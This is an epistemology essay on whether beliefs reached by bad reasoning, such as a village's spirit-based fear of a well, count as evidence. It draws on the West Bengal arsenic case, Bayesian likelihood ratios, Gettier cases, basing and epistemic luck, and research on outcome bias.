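# Right answers for wrong reasons: whether agreement among poor reasoners is evidence

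## The question and the tools for answering it

People often reach true conclusions by bad reasoning. This raises a problem in epistemology, the branch of philosophy concerned with knowledge and reasonable belief. Someone who has thought a matter through carefully and finds that most people disagree has to decide whether that disagreement counts as evidence if the majority reasoned badly. The same problem arises when the majority turns out to have been right and, less comfortably, when the majority agreed with the careful person all along.

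In an invented village, people disagree about whether a well is safe. Most believe that the water makes people ill because a spirit lives in the well. Three careful residents who do not believe in the spirit have tested the water with a kit and found nothing. They are 90% confident that the well is safe.

As long as the two sides disagree, the residents' question is about the claim itself. They want to know whether the water is safe to drink and whether the villagers' fear has any bearing on that.

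Now suppose a laboratory analyses the water and finds arsenic, at a concentration too low for the residents' kit to detect, so the majority was right. Nobody needs the villagers' opinion about this water any more, but it is still unclear how well each side reasoned. The residents may have made a mistake or only been unlucky, and the village still has to decide whom to trust about the next well.

In another version of the story, the kit does show arsenic, and the residents think the well is unsafe for that reason. The villagers also think it is unsafe, but because of a spirit. The residents have to decide whether the villagers' agreement should make them any more confident, or whether it should worry them.

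It is easy to mistake an answer to one of these questions for an answer to another. "The villagers were right, so the residents should have listened" goes from a fact about the water to a verdict on the reasoning. This step assumes that the villagers' fear was a sign of bad water at the time. The opposite mistake is "They believe in spirits, so the well is fine", which goes from the villagers' reasoning to a conclusion about the water.

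### A real well and a real kit

Something a little like this happened in West Bengal. Bradley's *Hellish Water* reports that when drillers sank the first deep tube-well in Nadia district in 1962, the people cried "Away, away, the water from Hell is coming out!" *Groundwater Arsenic Contamination in the Ganga River Basin* (Chakraborti, Singh and colleagues, 2018) recounts that the World Health Organization and UNICEF, however, recommended tube-wells because groundwater was relatively free of the germs that were killing people who drank from ponds and rivers, and that both overlooked the possibility of arsenic. Reports of arsenic poisoning in West Bengal date from 1983. Surveyors later found that the drinking water of hundreds of thousands of people contained arsenic at twenty to thirty times the level that the World Health Organization regarded as safe.

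The parallel is imperfect. Arsenic takes years to harm people, and by Bradley's account the cry went up when the first well was new, so the people of Nadia can hardly have been reacting to illness from its water. If the cry was right, it was probably by luck. The water may even have been clean in 1962, since the surveyors suspected that decades of heavy pumping had released the arsenic from the rock.

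The weak kit has a firmer basis in fact. Field kits came into use in Bangladesh in the 1990s, and *Environmental irony* (Atkins, Hassan and Dunn, 2007) describes the difficulty of making one that is accurate below 0.10 milligrams of arsenic per litre. The main laboratory method is accurate to 0.003. The World Health Organization's limit is 0.01, so water could contain several times the limit and still pass a field test. The paper cites a check of four common kits against a laboratory, in which the kits classified only 49.3% of 2,866 wells correctly. A later study of one widely used kit was more reassuring, finding a 12% discrepancy between field and laboratory results. Either way, a careful person could follow the instructions on such a kit and still get a safe reading from a contaminated well.

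### Credence, odds and the likelihood ratio

Philosophers call a person's degree of confidence in a claim a credence. It is how probable the person takes the claim to be, written as a number between 0 and 1. The three residents have a credence of 0.9 that the well is safe.

The effect of new evidence is easier to work out using odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003), a racehorse with odds of 7 to 5 of winning has seven chances in twelve of winning and five in twelve of losing. The residents' credence of 0.9 gives odds of 0.9 divided by 0.1, or 9 to 1.

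The strength of a piece of evidence is its likelihood ratio. This is how probable the evidence is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. With a medical test, the ratio for a positive result is the share of sick people who test positive divided by the share of healthy people who do. The rule for changing one's mind is then a single multiplication:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

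A ratio above 1 raises the odds and a ratio below 1 lowers them. A ratio of exactly 1 leaves them unchanged because the evidence supports both possibilities equally, as the University of Dundee's *Updating odds* explains.

We can apply this rule to the villagers' fear as we would to a test result. Suppose (the figures are made up) that across many villages, most people come to shun a well in 60% of the cases where it is unsafe and 20% of the cases where it is safe. For the claim that this well is safe, the likelihood ratio of the fear is then 0.2 divided by 0.6, or one third. The residents started at odds of 9 to 1, so their new odds are 3 to 1, a credence of 0.75. They should still think the well is probably safe, but the chance that it is unsafe has risen from one in ten to one in four, which matters to someone who plans to drink from it every day.

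The calculation works only if the starting odds come from the water test alone. If the residents had already adjusted their confidence because of the village's fear, they would be counting the fear twice. The 60% and the 20% also have to hold for wells that pass the kit, and they may not. A well with so little arsenic that the kit misses it will probably make fewer people ill than a badly poisoned one, so villagers who are good at spotting the worst wells may be much worse at spotting this one.

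The result depends on these figures. If villages shun safe wells as often as unsafe ones, the ratio is 1 and the residents should stay at 9 to 1. If villages shun safe wells more often than unsafe ones, the fear is a reason to be more confident that the water is good.

The sum has no term for how well the villagers reason, so their reasoning matters to the residents only through its effect on the two percentages.

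### Truth, justification and evidence about one's own judgment

The belief that the well is safe can be false and still have justification, meaning the support that makes it reasonable to hold, because its truth depends on the water and its justification depends on the believer's evidence. In the laboratory story, the residents' belief was false but may still have been reasonable. If they knew, or could easily have found out, that the kit missed low concentrations, then 90% was too high whatever the laboratory later found.

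Kelly (2011), in *Consensus Gentium*, gives a clearer case of reasonable belief in a falsehood. A man who hates a butler frames him for a crime so well that the police and the public have a great deal of evidence of the butler's guilt, all of it misleading. Everyone who believes the butler is guilty is reasonable but wrong. The villagers in the laboratory story, by contrast, have a true belief but no good support for it.

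Because truth and justification don't always go together, an outcome is an uncertain guide to the reasoning behind it. In a reply to the forum essay *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, a commenter called royf argued that a prediction is justified by how likely it was to come true, and that its coming true is only weak evidence of that likelihood.

First-order evidence bears directly on the claim. For the well, this includes the result on the test paper and any record of who fell ill. Higher-order evidence is about how well someone has judged the evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* gives the standard example. A pilot called Aisha works out from her gauges and maps that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii, and the readings strongly support that conclusion. Then she notices her altitude. The air is thin enough to impair a pilot's reasoning while leaving her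 feeling clear-headed, and pilots who do this kind of calculation at that height get it right only half the time.

The altitude has nothing to do with how much fuel is in the tank, yet it would be reckless of Aisha to fly on. The doubt is about her reasoning, so a colleague on the ground with the same readings would have no such worry. Many philosophers conclude that Aisha should become less confident that she has enough fuel. Others answer that the gauges and maps support her conclusion just as strongly as before, and that her confidence about the fuel should match that support.

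The three residents could find themselves in Aisha's position. They read a field kit by matching a coloured stain to a chart, and they might learn that they did this after two nights without sleep. That would give them a reason to doubt that they responded properly to what they saw. Learning that the kit cannot detect low concentrations would be more like learning that a red lamp is shining on a wall that looks red. They would still have responded properly to what they saw, but it would be weaker evidence than they thought.

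Disagreement can produce this second sort of doubt. If a fourth careful resident concluded from the same test paper that the water was bad, the other three would have some reason to suspect their own reading of it. Chen and Worsnip, in *Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence*, note that philosophers often treat disagreement between equals as a case of higher-order evidence, though the literature is unclear about what makes evidence higher-order. The villagers, however, have never looked at the test paper, so their fear can hardly show that the residents misread it. If the fear matters, it is mainly as a sign of something about the water that the residents have not noticed.

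### How a badly justified belief can still be informative

A belief can be evidence for other people even when its holders have no good reason to hold it, and the argument depends on this. The obvious objection is that if nobody had any evidence that the well was bad, the villagers could not create some merely by believing it. Kelly takes this objection seriously and answers it with a case from arithmetic.

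The members of a group independently do the same difficult calculation and, by an improbable accident, all make the same mistake and get the same wrong answer. None of them had a proper basis for that answer, and the truths they started from entail that it is false. But when they compare results, each should become more confident, because several people working separately do not usually get the same number unless it is correct. Their agreement is evidence for the answer, although in this case it is misleading.

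A belief reached by bad reasoning can still be evidence for an onlooker, because the onlooker and the believer have different evidence. The believer has a botched calculation or a story about a spirit, while the onlooker knows that this person, or this whole village, came to hold the belief, and can ask how often that happens when the belief is true and how often when it is false. Similarly, an owner who has seen a dog back away from bad water before will empty its bowl when it backs away again, even though the dog can't give a reason.

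A belief can also be justified without being informative to an onlooker. The man who framed the butler learns nothing about who did it from a county of people who reasonably believe the butler is guilty, because he knows where their evidence came from. A stranger who knows none of this should take the same consensus seriously. How informative a belief is depends on what the onlooker already knows, especially about how the belief came about.

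Kelly's arithmetic example gives only limited support for treating the villagers' fear as evidence. The people in his group made one mistake, but their agreement carries weight because they are normally good at sums. The villagers make the same mistake every time they blame a spirit. The example proves that an unjustified belief *can* be evidence, but leaves open whether the beliefs of habitually bad reasoners ever are. The villagers' fear is evidence of bad water only if bad water somehow makes the fear more likely.

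There might be one. Perhaps several families who drank from the well fell ill, their neighbours noticed, and the village later blamed the spirit. In that case the explanation is worthless, but the village would probably not have come to fear the well if the water had been good. Or perhaps a child drowned there two generations ago and the story of the spirit dates from the funeral. Then the village would fear the well whether or not the water was bad, so the likelihood ratio is 1.

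John Stuart Mill, whom Kelly quotes, called other people's opinions "second-hand evidence" and thought they should merely prompt a thinker to find and weigh the reasons behind them. Kelly replies that this undervalues them, since a thinker may weigh the reasons wrongly and can use other people's verdicts as a check. Mill's advice has a different problem in the village, because villagers asked for their reasons would talk about the spirit whether the fear began with sickness or with a drowning. The residents would do better to ask when people first began to avoid the well, and who was ill then.

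## How a true belief can rest on a bad reason

A person can have a good reason for a belief without believing it for that reason. A villager who saw the neighbours fall ill has a good reason to avoid the well, but may avoid it only because of the spirit. In *Believing For a Reason*, Turri imagines a juror who has paid close attention throughout a trial and heard strong evidence that the defendant is guilty, which he is. But she disregards the evidence and tosses a coin, heads for guilty and tails for not guilty. It lands heads, so she believes he is guilty.

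Philosophers would say that the juror has propositional justification but lacks doxastic justification. She has propositional justification because her evidence makes it reasonable to believe that the man is guilty. On the usual view, she would have doxastic justification only if she believed it because of that evidence and used the evidence properly. Basing is the relation between a belief and the reason for which someone actually holds it, and the juror bases her belief on the coin.

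People can also have the right basis for a belief and misuse it. Suppose another juror believes the man is guilty because an eyewitness identified him, but would have believed any witness, even one who had been facing the other way. Broncano-Berrocal argues in *Is Lucky Belief Justified?* that luck in how someone forms a belief can leave it unjustified even when its basis is good.

### What makes something the reason for a belief

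The most common account of basing is causal. Turri argues for it because reasons make a difference. If we learned that the eyewitness had no effect on whether the juror believed the man was guilty, or on how strongly, we would conclude that the eyewitness was not her reason. Something must also explain why a person believes for one reason rather than another. Turri describes a butcher who can judge the weight of meat by eye as reliably as a digital scale. He sees a slab on the scale. The display reads 25 pounds and the slab looks like 25 pounds to him, but he forms his belief for only one of these reasons. The natural explanation is that only one of them caused the belief.

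But not every cause of a belief is a reason for it. In an example from Alvin Plantinga, a man sees Sylvia, becomes flustered, drops his tea and scalds his leg. His belief that he sees Sylvia helped to cause his belief that his leg hurts, but it is no reason to think so. Turri proposes that a cause counts as a reason only if it works through the person's cognitive traits, such as a habit of trusting one's eyes or of drawing a certain kind of inference. No such trait connects the man's two beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* describes Kevin McCain's solution, which counts only direct causes. An awkward result is that the conclusion of a long argument then rests only on the last step, not on the premises at the start.

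The main rival is the doxastic account, on which people believe something for whatever reasons they judge to be good evidence for it. Some philosophers favour it because of a case from Keith Lehrer. A superstitious lawyer becomes convinced by a reading of the cards that his client did not commit the last of eight murders. He then finds a complicated argument that proves this, and he sees that it is correct. But the crimes are so horrible that he badly wants to believe the killer of all eight victims has been caught, and without the cards the argument could never overcome this desire. Lehrer thought the argument still gives the lawyer knowledge. Alvin Goldman disagreed, because the cards alone make the lawyer believe his client is innocent.

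Turri's case of a man called Martin is a problem for the doxastic account. Martin believes that there is a lot of water under the surface of Mars and that the conditions for life are abundant throughout the universe. He judges each to be good evidence of life elsewhere in the universe. Months of looking for an academic job have exhausted him, and only the second has any influence on his belief that such life exists. The doxastic account implies that he believes for both reasons, because he thinks both are good. But people can surely accept that a reason is good and remain unmoved by it.

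The choice between these accounts matters for the village. On the doxastic account, the villagers' reason is the spirit, because that is what they would cite. On the causal account, they may be mistaken about their own reasons. If they became afraid because families fell ill, and only later told a story to explain it, the illness may be their reason. The causal account handles Martin better, and it is also more useful to the residents, who want to know whether the villagers would have been afraid if the water had been good.

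The illness, like the sight of Sylvia, could also have caused the fear without being a reason for it. Perhaps it caused such panic that the village believed the first preacher who came along, and he happened to preach about wells. The fear would still be a sign that people had been ill.

### Ways of being right by luck

Epistemic luck is luck in having a true belief, and the simplest kind is a lucky guess. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Luck* gives the example of Dylan, a card player who has to say which card is on top of a shuffled deck of 32. He likes jacks and comes to believe that it is the jack of hearts, which it is. He has no evidence, and his chance of being right is one in 32.

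The juror's luck is different because she had good evidence and did not use it. Silva discusses a similar case in *Does Doxastic Justification Have a Basing Requirement?* Henry understands several compelling arguments for the theory of evolution but stubbornly refuses to accept it. Then a tarot reader tells him the theory is true, and he believes her. Henry already had all the evidence he needed, and the tarot reading matched it by coincidence.

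Someone can also use good evidence well and still be right by accident. Bertrand Russell described a man who looks at a stopped clock just when it happens to show the right time. He used the example to show that a true belief need not be knowledge. Most philosophers at the time thought that a true belief was knowledge if it was also justified, but Gettier (1963), in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, gave a counterexample. Smith has strong evidence that Jones will get a job they have both applied for, and he has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. He concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith will get the job, and he also has ten coins in his own pocket without knowing it. His belief is true and justified, but it is not knowledge, because he based it on the coins in Jones's pocket.

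Smith reasoned from a false belief about Jones, but a person can also be right by luck when all of their evidence is true. In a case from Brian Skyrms, Pete knows that matches of a certain brand have always lit when struck, so he expects the next one to light. That match is the first defective one, and friction could never light it. It lights only because a burst of radiation ignites it just as he strikes.

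Careful people can also hold a true belief for a bad reason. In the version of the well story where the kit shows arsenic, suppose damp had spoiled the test papers, so they would have changed colour in any water. The residents' belief is true because the well does contain arsenic, and it is also reasonable if they had no sign that the papers were spoiled.

### True conclusions from false premises

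Ted Warfield and Peter Klein have argued that people can sometimes gain knowledge by reasoning from a falsehood. Hofmann and Kohl (2025) simplify Warfield's best-known case in *No Knowledge from Falsehood but from Reflective Knowledge*. Someone miscounts the 52 people in a room as 53 and concludes that there are fewer than 100. Her premise is false, but it seems odd to deny that she knows the conclusion. In Klein's example, a man remembers his secretary telling him on Friday that he has an appointment on Monday. The secretary actually told him on Thursday, but Klein thinks the man still knows about his appointment.

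Klein sets conditions on when a false belief can do this. The person must be justified in holding it, and it must imply a truth that supports the conclusion on its own. Whatever justifies the false belief must also support that truth. "My secretary told me on Friday" implies "My secretary told me", which is all the man needs. Smith's belief about Jones also implies a truth, that Jones has ten coins, but that truth doesn't help Smith work out what is in the pocket of the man who will get the job. Hofmann and Kohl object that a general rule separating the good cases from Gettier's is much harder to find than it looks.

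Critics of Warfield and Klein usually accept that these people have knowledge but deny that it comes from the falsehood. Montminy, in *Knowledge Despite Falsehood*, argues that the false premise is not essential to it. Hofmann and Kohl think the person counting relies on two truths, that her count came to 53 and that such a count is unlikely to be wrong by more than about five. Borchert, Comesaña and Kearl, in *Knowledge from Blindspots*, reply with cases in which, they argue, the inference needs the false premise. Turri, in *Knowledge From Falsehood*, tested what people generally think and found that they credit someone with knowledge in such cases even when they judge the premise false. This is some evidence about how people use the word "know", but it can't show which belief the knowledge comes from.

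Another of Klein's cases is more like the village example. Virginia's parents tell her that Santa Claus will put presents under the tree, and she infers that there will be presents on Christmas morning. Klein holds that she knows this. Hofmann and Kohl answer that she can rely on the weaker but true claim that there were presents in earlier years. On either view, her conclusion is good because the parents who tell her the story reliably provide the presents.

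The belief that a spirit makes drinkers ill also implies that drinkers fall ill, which would be a good reason to avoid the well. If the story arose because families were sick, the villagers are in a similar position to Virginia. Their claim to knowledge is weaker than hers, since Klein requires them to be justified in believing in the spirit, and it is debatable whether the village elders' word is enough. If the story arose from a drowning, its origin doesn't support the claim about illness, and the villagers are more like Dylan with his card.

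### Why basing matters when the evidence is already there

The philosophers Bondy and Pritchard have raised a puzzle about people like the juror. A second juror might hear the same evidence and, because of it, believe that the man is guilty. Given that evidence, his guilt is equally probable in both cases. If the purpose of having reasons is to believe what is true, it is hard to see what the first juror is missing.

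They answer that she is lucky to have good reasons for what she believes. They count an event as lucky if it could easily have failed to happen from the same starting point. The prosecution might easily have botched its case while the coin still landed heads, and the juror would then have believed the man guilty with nothing to support it. The second juror would have noticed that the case was weak. People who base a belief on good reasons avoid the risk of holding it without any.

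We can test this answer by removing the luck. Suppose a dozen cameras filmed the crime, so that strong evidence was bound to come out at the trial. The juror who tosses a coin is then in no danger of lacking good reasons to believe the man guilty. Bondy and Pritchard accept this, but reply that she would not normally know her evidence was so secure. She ought to regard her method as risky, just as a rally driver with an unseen guardian angel ought to regard the driving as dangerous. Their answer covers many cases, but not the one in which she knows the evidence is secure and follows the coin anyway. They concede that neither luck nor risk would explain what was wrong there, and say instead that her success would owe nothing to her own thinking.

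They may have conceded too much, because their definition of luck is doubtful. Broncano-Berrocal describes a man who mistakes a branch for a snake and concludes that there is a snake in the tree. A snake has always lived on the far side of the trunk and always will, so the man's belief could not easily have been false. It is still a coincidence that he is right, just as it is a coincidence that the juror's coin agrees with the cameras, however secure the film is.

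Silva rejects the puzzle's assumption that a belief needs a good basis to be justified. He compares the juror to a man who feeds starving children so that he can extract favours from them later. Feeding them is permissible, though the man is at fault for his motives. Silva thinks the juror's belief may likewise be justified, although she deserves no praise for holding it. But he agrees that she lacks knowledge, because she is right by accident. So the dispute is partly about where to apply the word "justified".

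A stranger who has not heard the evidence can learn something from the belief of the second juror, who followed it. Suppose, with invented figures, that such jurors come to believe in guilt in 90% of trials where the defendant is guilty and 10% where he is innocent. The likelihood ratio of their belief is then 0.9/0.1, or 9. The ratio for the first juror's belief is 1, because a fair coin lands heads half the time in both kinds of trial. She heard all the evidence, but none of it affected her belief, so the stranger can't learn anything about it from what she believes.

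A bad reason can be more informative than a coin flip. In another of Turri's examples, which Silva discusses, a juror ignores the evidence and believes that the defendant is guilty because he looks suspicious. That is a poor reason, but her belief would still be evidence of guilt for the stranger if guilty defendants look suspicious more often than innocent ones.

### What is lost when a true belief is badly held

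Philosophers have asked what a true belief lacks when its holder has no good grounds for it since at least Plato's *Meno* (trans. W.R.M. Lamb, 1924). Socrates imagines a man who has never been to the city of Larissa but has a correct opinion about the way there. This man would guide other travellers just as well as someone who knew the road, so Meno wonders why anyone should value knowledge more than correct opinion. Socrates compares true opinions to the statues of the legendary sculptor Daedalus, which were said to run away unless someone fastened them down. He says true opinions do good while they stay, but they don't stay long unless their holder works out why they are true.

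A modern objection from Linda Zagzebski makes Meno's question harder to answer. She points out that a good cup of coffee is no better for having come from a reliable machine. Reliable machines are valuable because they tend to make good coffee, and this cup is already good. Similarly, if a good way of forming beliefs is valuable only because it tends to produce true ones, it seems to add no value to a belief that is already true. Philosophers call this the swamping problem, because the value of the belief's truth seems to leave nothing for its source to add.

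*The Value of Knowledge*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes J. Adam Carter and Benjamin Jarvis's reply to the objection that a good source adds no value to a belief that is already true. They argue that a good source should then also add nothing to a false belief, since the truth it was meant to secure is missing. Justification would then never make any belief better, which is hard to accept. *In Defence of Swamping* (Dutant 2013) defends the objection by distinguishing value from expected value. A lottery ticket with better odds is worth more before the draw, but two winning tickets with the same prize are worth the same afterwards. On this view, knowledge only appears to be more valuable than true belief.

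The objection is most persuasive when we consider a single belief at a single moment and care only whether it is true. But the villagers have to keep relying on their belief. Suppose a travelling healer announces that he has driven out the spirit. Villagers who avoided the well only because of the spirit will start drinking from it again, although the arsenic is still there. The residents who avoided it because of the kit will keep avoiding it. The belief based on the spirit lacks the stability that Plato had in mind.

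In the second chapter of *On Liberty*, John Stuart Mill similarly warns that beliefs held without real conviction tend to give way "before the slightest semblance of an argument". But he also considers a true belief that persists because its holder won't listen to argument. Mill calls this a prejudice and says that a truth held this way is only "one superstition the more". Plato's complaint doesn't apply here, since the belief is tied down too firmly. Its holder would keep it even if it stopped being true. If the village installed a filter that removed the arsenic, people who feared the spirit might go on walking miles for water. Someone who holds a belief for good reasons can resist bad arguments against it and still give it up when the facts change.

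Mill's own standard is very demanding. He thinks people should know the best arguments against their opinions, preferably from someone who believes them, and that 99 in 100 educated people don't. He makes an exception for mathematics, where all the argument is on one side. He also considers the view that ordinary people can leave difficult objections to experts, and replies that the experts still need others to be free to raise those objections. It seems right to let people rely on experts in this way. The three residents probably can't explain the chemistry of their kit, but they are not prejudiced if they have good reason to trust the people who made it.

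A true belief held for a bad reason may also be no help in new cases. The man with the right opinion about the road to Larissa may get lost if a flood closes it. A villager who thinks a spirit makes the old well dangerous can't tell whether a new one nearby will be dangerous too, while a resident who knows about the arsenic will suspect that the same rock lies under both. Mill observes that people can repeat a proverb all their lives and learn what it means only from a misfortune it could have prevented. Plato says that statesmen such as Themistocles, who governed by right opinion, could not make others like themselves. Still, some people judge one new case after another correctly without being able to say how.

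Finally, a believer who is right for a bad reason can lose credit for being right. Wayne Riggs and John Greco argue that knowledge is better than true belief because the knower is responsible for having got things right. Some philosophers support this kind of view by pointing out that a thing's value can depend on its history. People would, for example, value a dress that belonged to Princess Diana more than a perfect copy. Jason Baehr argues instead that theories of credit give us grounds for denying that knowledge has any extra value.

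In Silva's example of missing credit, an archer wrongly believes his task is to shoot animals that run across the field. He aims at a bird and instead hits the bullseye, which was his real task. He deserves no praise for taking that shot, though he may deserve some for his effort. The residents in the laboratory story could likewise deserve credit for testing the water carefully, although they were wrong about it. That credit does not help anyone who drank from the well, and it does not show that the residents' next test will be any better.

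## What being proved right shows about the reasoning

The laboratory's finding of arsenic doesn't prove that the villagers reasoned well and the three residents reasoned badly. That may be true, and somebody in the village is bound to tell the residents so once the result is known. Psychologists use the term outcome bias for the tendency to give a result too much weight when judging the decision behind it.

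### How people judge decisions by their results

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, gave 20 students a list of 15 medical decisions. In one case, a 55-year-old man has a heart condition that causes him pain and has forced him to stop working. An operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to go ahead. The list included two versions of this case, placed well apart, one in which the operation succeeded and one in which the man died. The students rated the quality of the thinking behind each decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The physician's decision received an average rating of 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died. Across seven matched pairs of cases, ratings averaged 0.70 points higher when the result was good.

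The researchers asked the last eight students whether outcomes should count. Seven said no, and those seven showed the bias anyway.

Students might have suspected that the physician knew more than the description revealed, which would make a death some evidence of a bad decision. A later experiment made this suspicion less plausible by using gambles on a fair roulette wheel. In one, a man turns down a guaranteed $200 for an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, students rated his decision 7.5 on average when he won and −6.5 when he lost.

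In another experiment, 111 members of a class on decision making imagined that a fellow student was choosing decks of cards for both of them, and that each would get $20 for a red card. The student drew first from a deck with an unknown mix of colours and then switched to an ordinary deck. A red card was a good reason to stay with the unknown deck and a black one was a good reason to leave it, so switching after a loss was a better choice than switching after a win. But when the student won both times, 13 of 29 people became more willing to let that student choose for them again, and one became less willing. When the student lost both times, three of 29 became more willing and 12 became less willing.

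Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart case with 692 people, each of whom read only one version. On average, participants rated the decision 1.78 when the man lived and 0.68 when he died. This is good evidence that the effect is real, though it comes from a single story. The results also complicate the idea that people who judge by outcomes are breaking their own rule, because most participants thought the outcome should count and only 44 said it should not. Those 44 still rated the decision higher when the man lived (1.71) than when he died (0.96).

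People judge beliefs in much the same way. In *The Radicalism of Truth-insensitive Epistemology*, Turri tested 961 people with stories like this one: Maria owns over ten thousand watches and consults a very accurate inventory to see whether she has a certain Rolex. The inventory lists one. Participants chose what she should believe, or what her evidence justified her in believing. When the belief was true, 72% chose outright belief, compared with only 28% when it was false. Turri concludes that philosophers who separate justification from truth depart from ordinary practice. In a reply, *Is belief evaluation truth sensitive?*, Weissglass (2021) describes that separation as the traditional view.

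Turri's result may partly reflect how he asked the question. The participants knew whether Maria had the watch, and they answered by choosing statements such as "I have one", so some may have just picked the true statement. Even if people use the word "justified" as Turri thinks, the residents would still need to know whether their way of testing wells is any good.

### When an outcome is fair evidence

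Baron and Hershey think that outcomes are sometimes relevant to judging a decision. They told their participants everything the decision maker knew, but onlookers outside a laboratory rarely know that much. If all we know is that a space shuttle was lost, we can reasonably suspect that someone decided badly. We can also learn about the odds from results, as when we draw cards from a deck whose mix of colours we don't know. Someone who already knows that half the cards are red learns nothing about the mix from drawing a few.

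Hedden argues in *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias* that hindsight bias is often rational. Hindsight bias is the tendency to think, once something has happened, that the earlier evidence pointed to it more strongly than it seemed to at the time. Jurors who know that a train derailed, for example, tend to think that the railway should have seen it coming. The jurors have not seen everything that the railway's staff saw. But evidence points towards the truth more often than not, so the derailment is a sign that the unseen evidence pointed towards it.

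A person who has all the evidence can still be unsure what it supports. Hedden imagines someone analysing data on a chemical and a rare cancer who can't remember which of two versions of a formula is right. One version gives an exposed person a 0.999 chance of getting the cancer, and the other gives 0.001. If an exposed person then gets the cancer, the first version is much more likely to be right.

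Bronfman, in *Rationality in Hindsight*, applies the same idea to failed predictions. We should think an event more likely if we suppose good reasoning would lead us to expect it. So if it doesn't happen, that is some evidence that good reasoning would not have led us to expect it. Bronfman compares this to ten heads in a row from a coin that is either fair or double-headed. A fair coin can land that way, and someone who began almost sure the coin was fair may reasonably still think so, but the run is evidence against it.

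In 1992, Hershey and Baron argued that research on judging by outcomes had failed to show a bias. Lipshitz replied in *Judgment by Outcomes* (1995) that their argument is a probabilistic version of affirming the consequent, the fallacy of inferring A from "if A then B" and B. But a good result can reasonably make us somewhat more confident that the reasoning was good, provided that good reasoning makes such a result more likely. A doctor makes the same kind of inference when a patient's fever makes flu more likely. It would be a fallacy to conclude from the result that the reasoning must have been good.

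A good record most directly supports the claim that a method works. Bronfman mentions a superstitious theory of lottery numbers that keeps winning because someone has rigged the lottery to match it. Its record would eventually be a reason to bet on it, although its inventor never had any reason to believe it. Similarly, a long run of correct warnings would be a reason to listen to the villagers, but it would not make the spirit a good reason to avoid a well.

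Judging a decision by its outcome is a mistake when the onlooker already knows what the decision maker knew and how strongly it supported the decision. The man at the roulette wheel had an 80% chance of winning $300, and losing doesn't change that. Hedden's arguments are no excuse for the students who marked the man down for losing, because there was no hidden evidence to infer and no difficult formula to apply. Hedden accepts that it is also a mistake to revise a judgment too much when the outcome does carry information. The right amount of revision depends on the likelihood ratio.

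### How much one result is worth

Suppose there is a 20% chance that the villagers have a method that is right about wells 80% of the time, and an 80% chance that they are guessing and so are right half the time. These figures are invented. A "method" here can be anything that makes their opinions depend on the water, including a process they could not describe.

The villagers are right about the well. The probability of this was 0.8 if they have the method and 0.5 if they are guessing, a ratio of 1.6. The odds that they have the method therefore rise from 1:4 to 1.6:4, or from a probability of 20% to about 29%, so it is still more than twice as likely that they were guessing. The forum commenter royf called a prediction's coming true weak evidence that it was justified, and this example shows roughly how weak it can be.

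A long record is much more informative. If they answer ten separate questions correctly, we multiply the odds by 1.6 ten times, or by about 110 in total, and the 20% rises to about 96%. Eight correct answers out of ten, the expected average for the method, raise the 20% only to about 63%, because each wrong answer multiplies the odds by 0.2/0.5, or 0.4.

Before the laboratory reports its result, there is a 90% chance that the residents are good forecasters, whose 90% judgments come true nine times in ten, and a 10% chance that they are guessing. They were 90% confident that the well was safe, and it was not. A good forecaster is wrong one time in ten and a guesser one time in two, so the likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.5, or 0.2. The odds that the residents are good forecasters therefore fall from 9:1 to 1.8:1, which lowers the probability from 90% to about 64%.

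If the well had been safe, the probability that the residents were good forecasters would have risen only from 90% to about 94%. Even a perfect forecaster is only twice as likely to be right as someone who flips a coin, so a single success can at most double the odds that a forecaster is good. A failure can lower those odds by any factor, and it lowers them more when the claim was more confident. If the residents had been 99% confident, a failure would have been fifty times as likely from a guesser as from a good forecaster, and the 90% would have fallen to about 15%. If they had been 60% confident, it would have fallen only to about 88%.

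An occasional failure need not discredit a good forecaster, because successes are more frequent. If nine of ten predictions made at 90% confidence come true, the odds that the forecaster is right 90% of the time, rather than half the time, rise by a factor of about 40. A single failure is alarming mainly when there is little other evidence.

The village also has to decide whom to trust about the next well. On these figures, the villagers' chance of being right about it has risen from 56% to 59%, and the residents' chance has fallen from 86% to 76%. The residents are still more likely to be right, even though they were wrong this time and the villagers were right. Someone who started with a lower opinion of the residents could conclude the opposite, but more because of that opinion than because of the arsenic result.

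The figures also assume that a guesser would call this well bad only half the time. But some villages may fear every well. Such a village is certain to be right about a bad well, so it is slightly more likely to be right about this one than a village using the 80% method. To tell the two apart, we need to know how often the villagers have shunned safe wells.

### People picked out because they were right

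If 1,000 people guess the answers to ten yes-or-no questions, about one will get all ten right, because each has a 1 in 1,024 chance. That person may become famous for it, and the record will look like skill to anyone who never hears of the other 999.

The earlier figure of 96% for ten correct answers assumed a 20% chance at the start that the person had the 80% method. If one person in five has the method, then most people with perfect scores have it, however large the crowd. But if only one person in a thousand has it, someone with a perfect score has only about a 10% chance of having it. People who search a large crowd for a prophet usually have little reason to think that prophets are common, so they should start with a low probability. The simplest way to check someone with a perfect score is to ask them some new questions, since a guesser will get about half of them wrong.

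Choosing among one person's answers is worse. Suppose the villagers have twenty old fears about local dangers, and a visitor has a laboratory test them until one turns out to be correct. The visitor would almost certainly find one even if the villagers had guessed every time. The likelihood ratio of "they were right about something" is therefore close to 1, so it is hardly evidence that they reasoned well.

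This applies to failures as well. Dorst (2023), in *Being Rational and Being Wrong*, points out that even perfectly reasonable people will look overconfident if we consider only the questions they got wrong. If the residents have tested thirty wells and the village talks only about this one, the residents are entitled to bring up the other twenty-nine.

### What the residents should examine

A person is calibrated at 90% if nine in ten of the claims they are 90% confident in are true, so a calibrated person is still wrong about one such claim in ten. The residents' mistake about the well may have been one of these errors, in which case they have nothing to correct. But anyone who has just been wrong can say this, and one well isn't enough to tell whether it is true.

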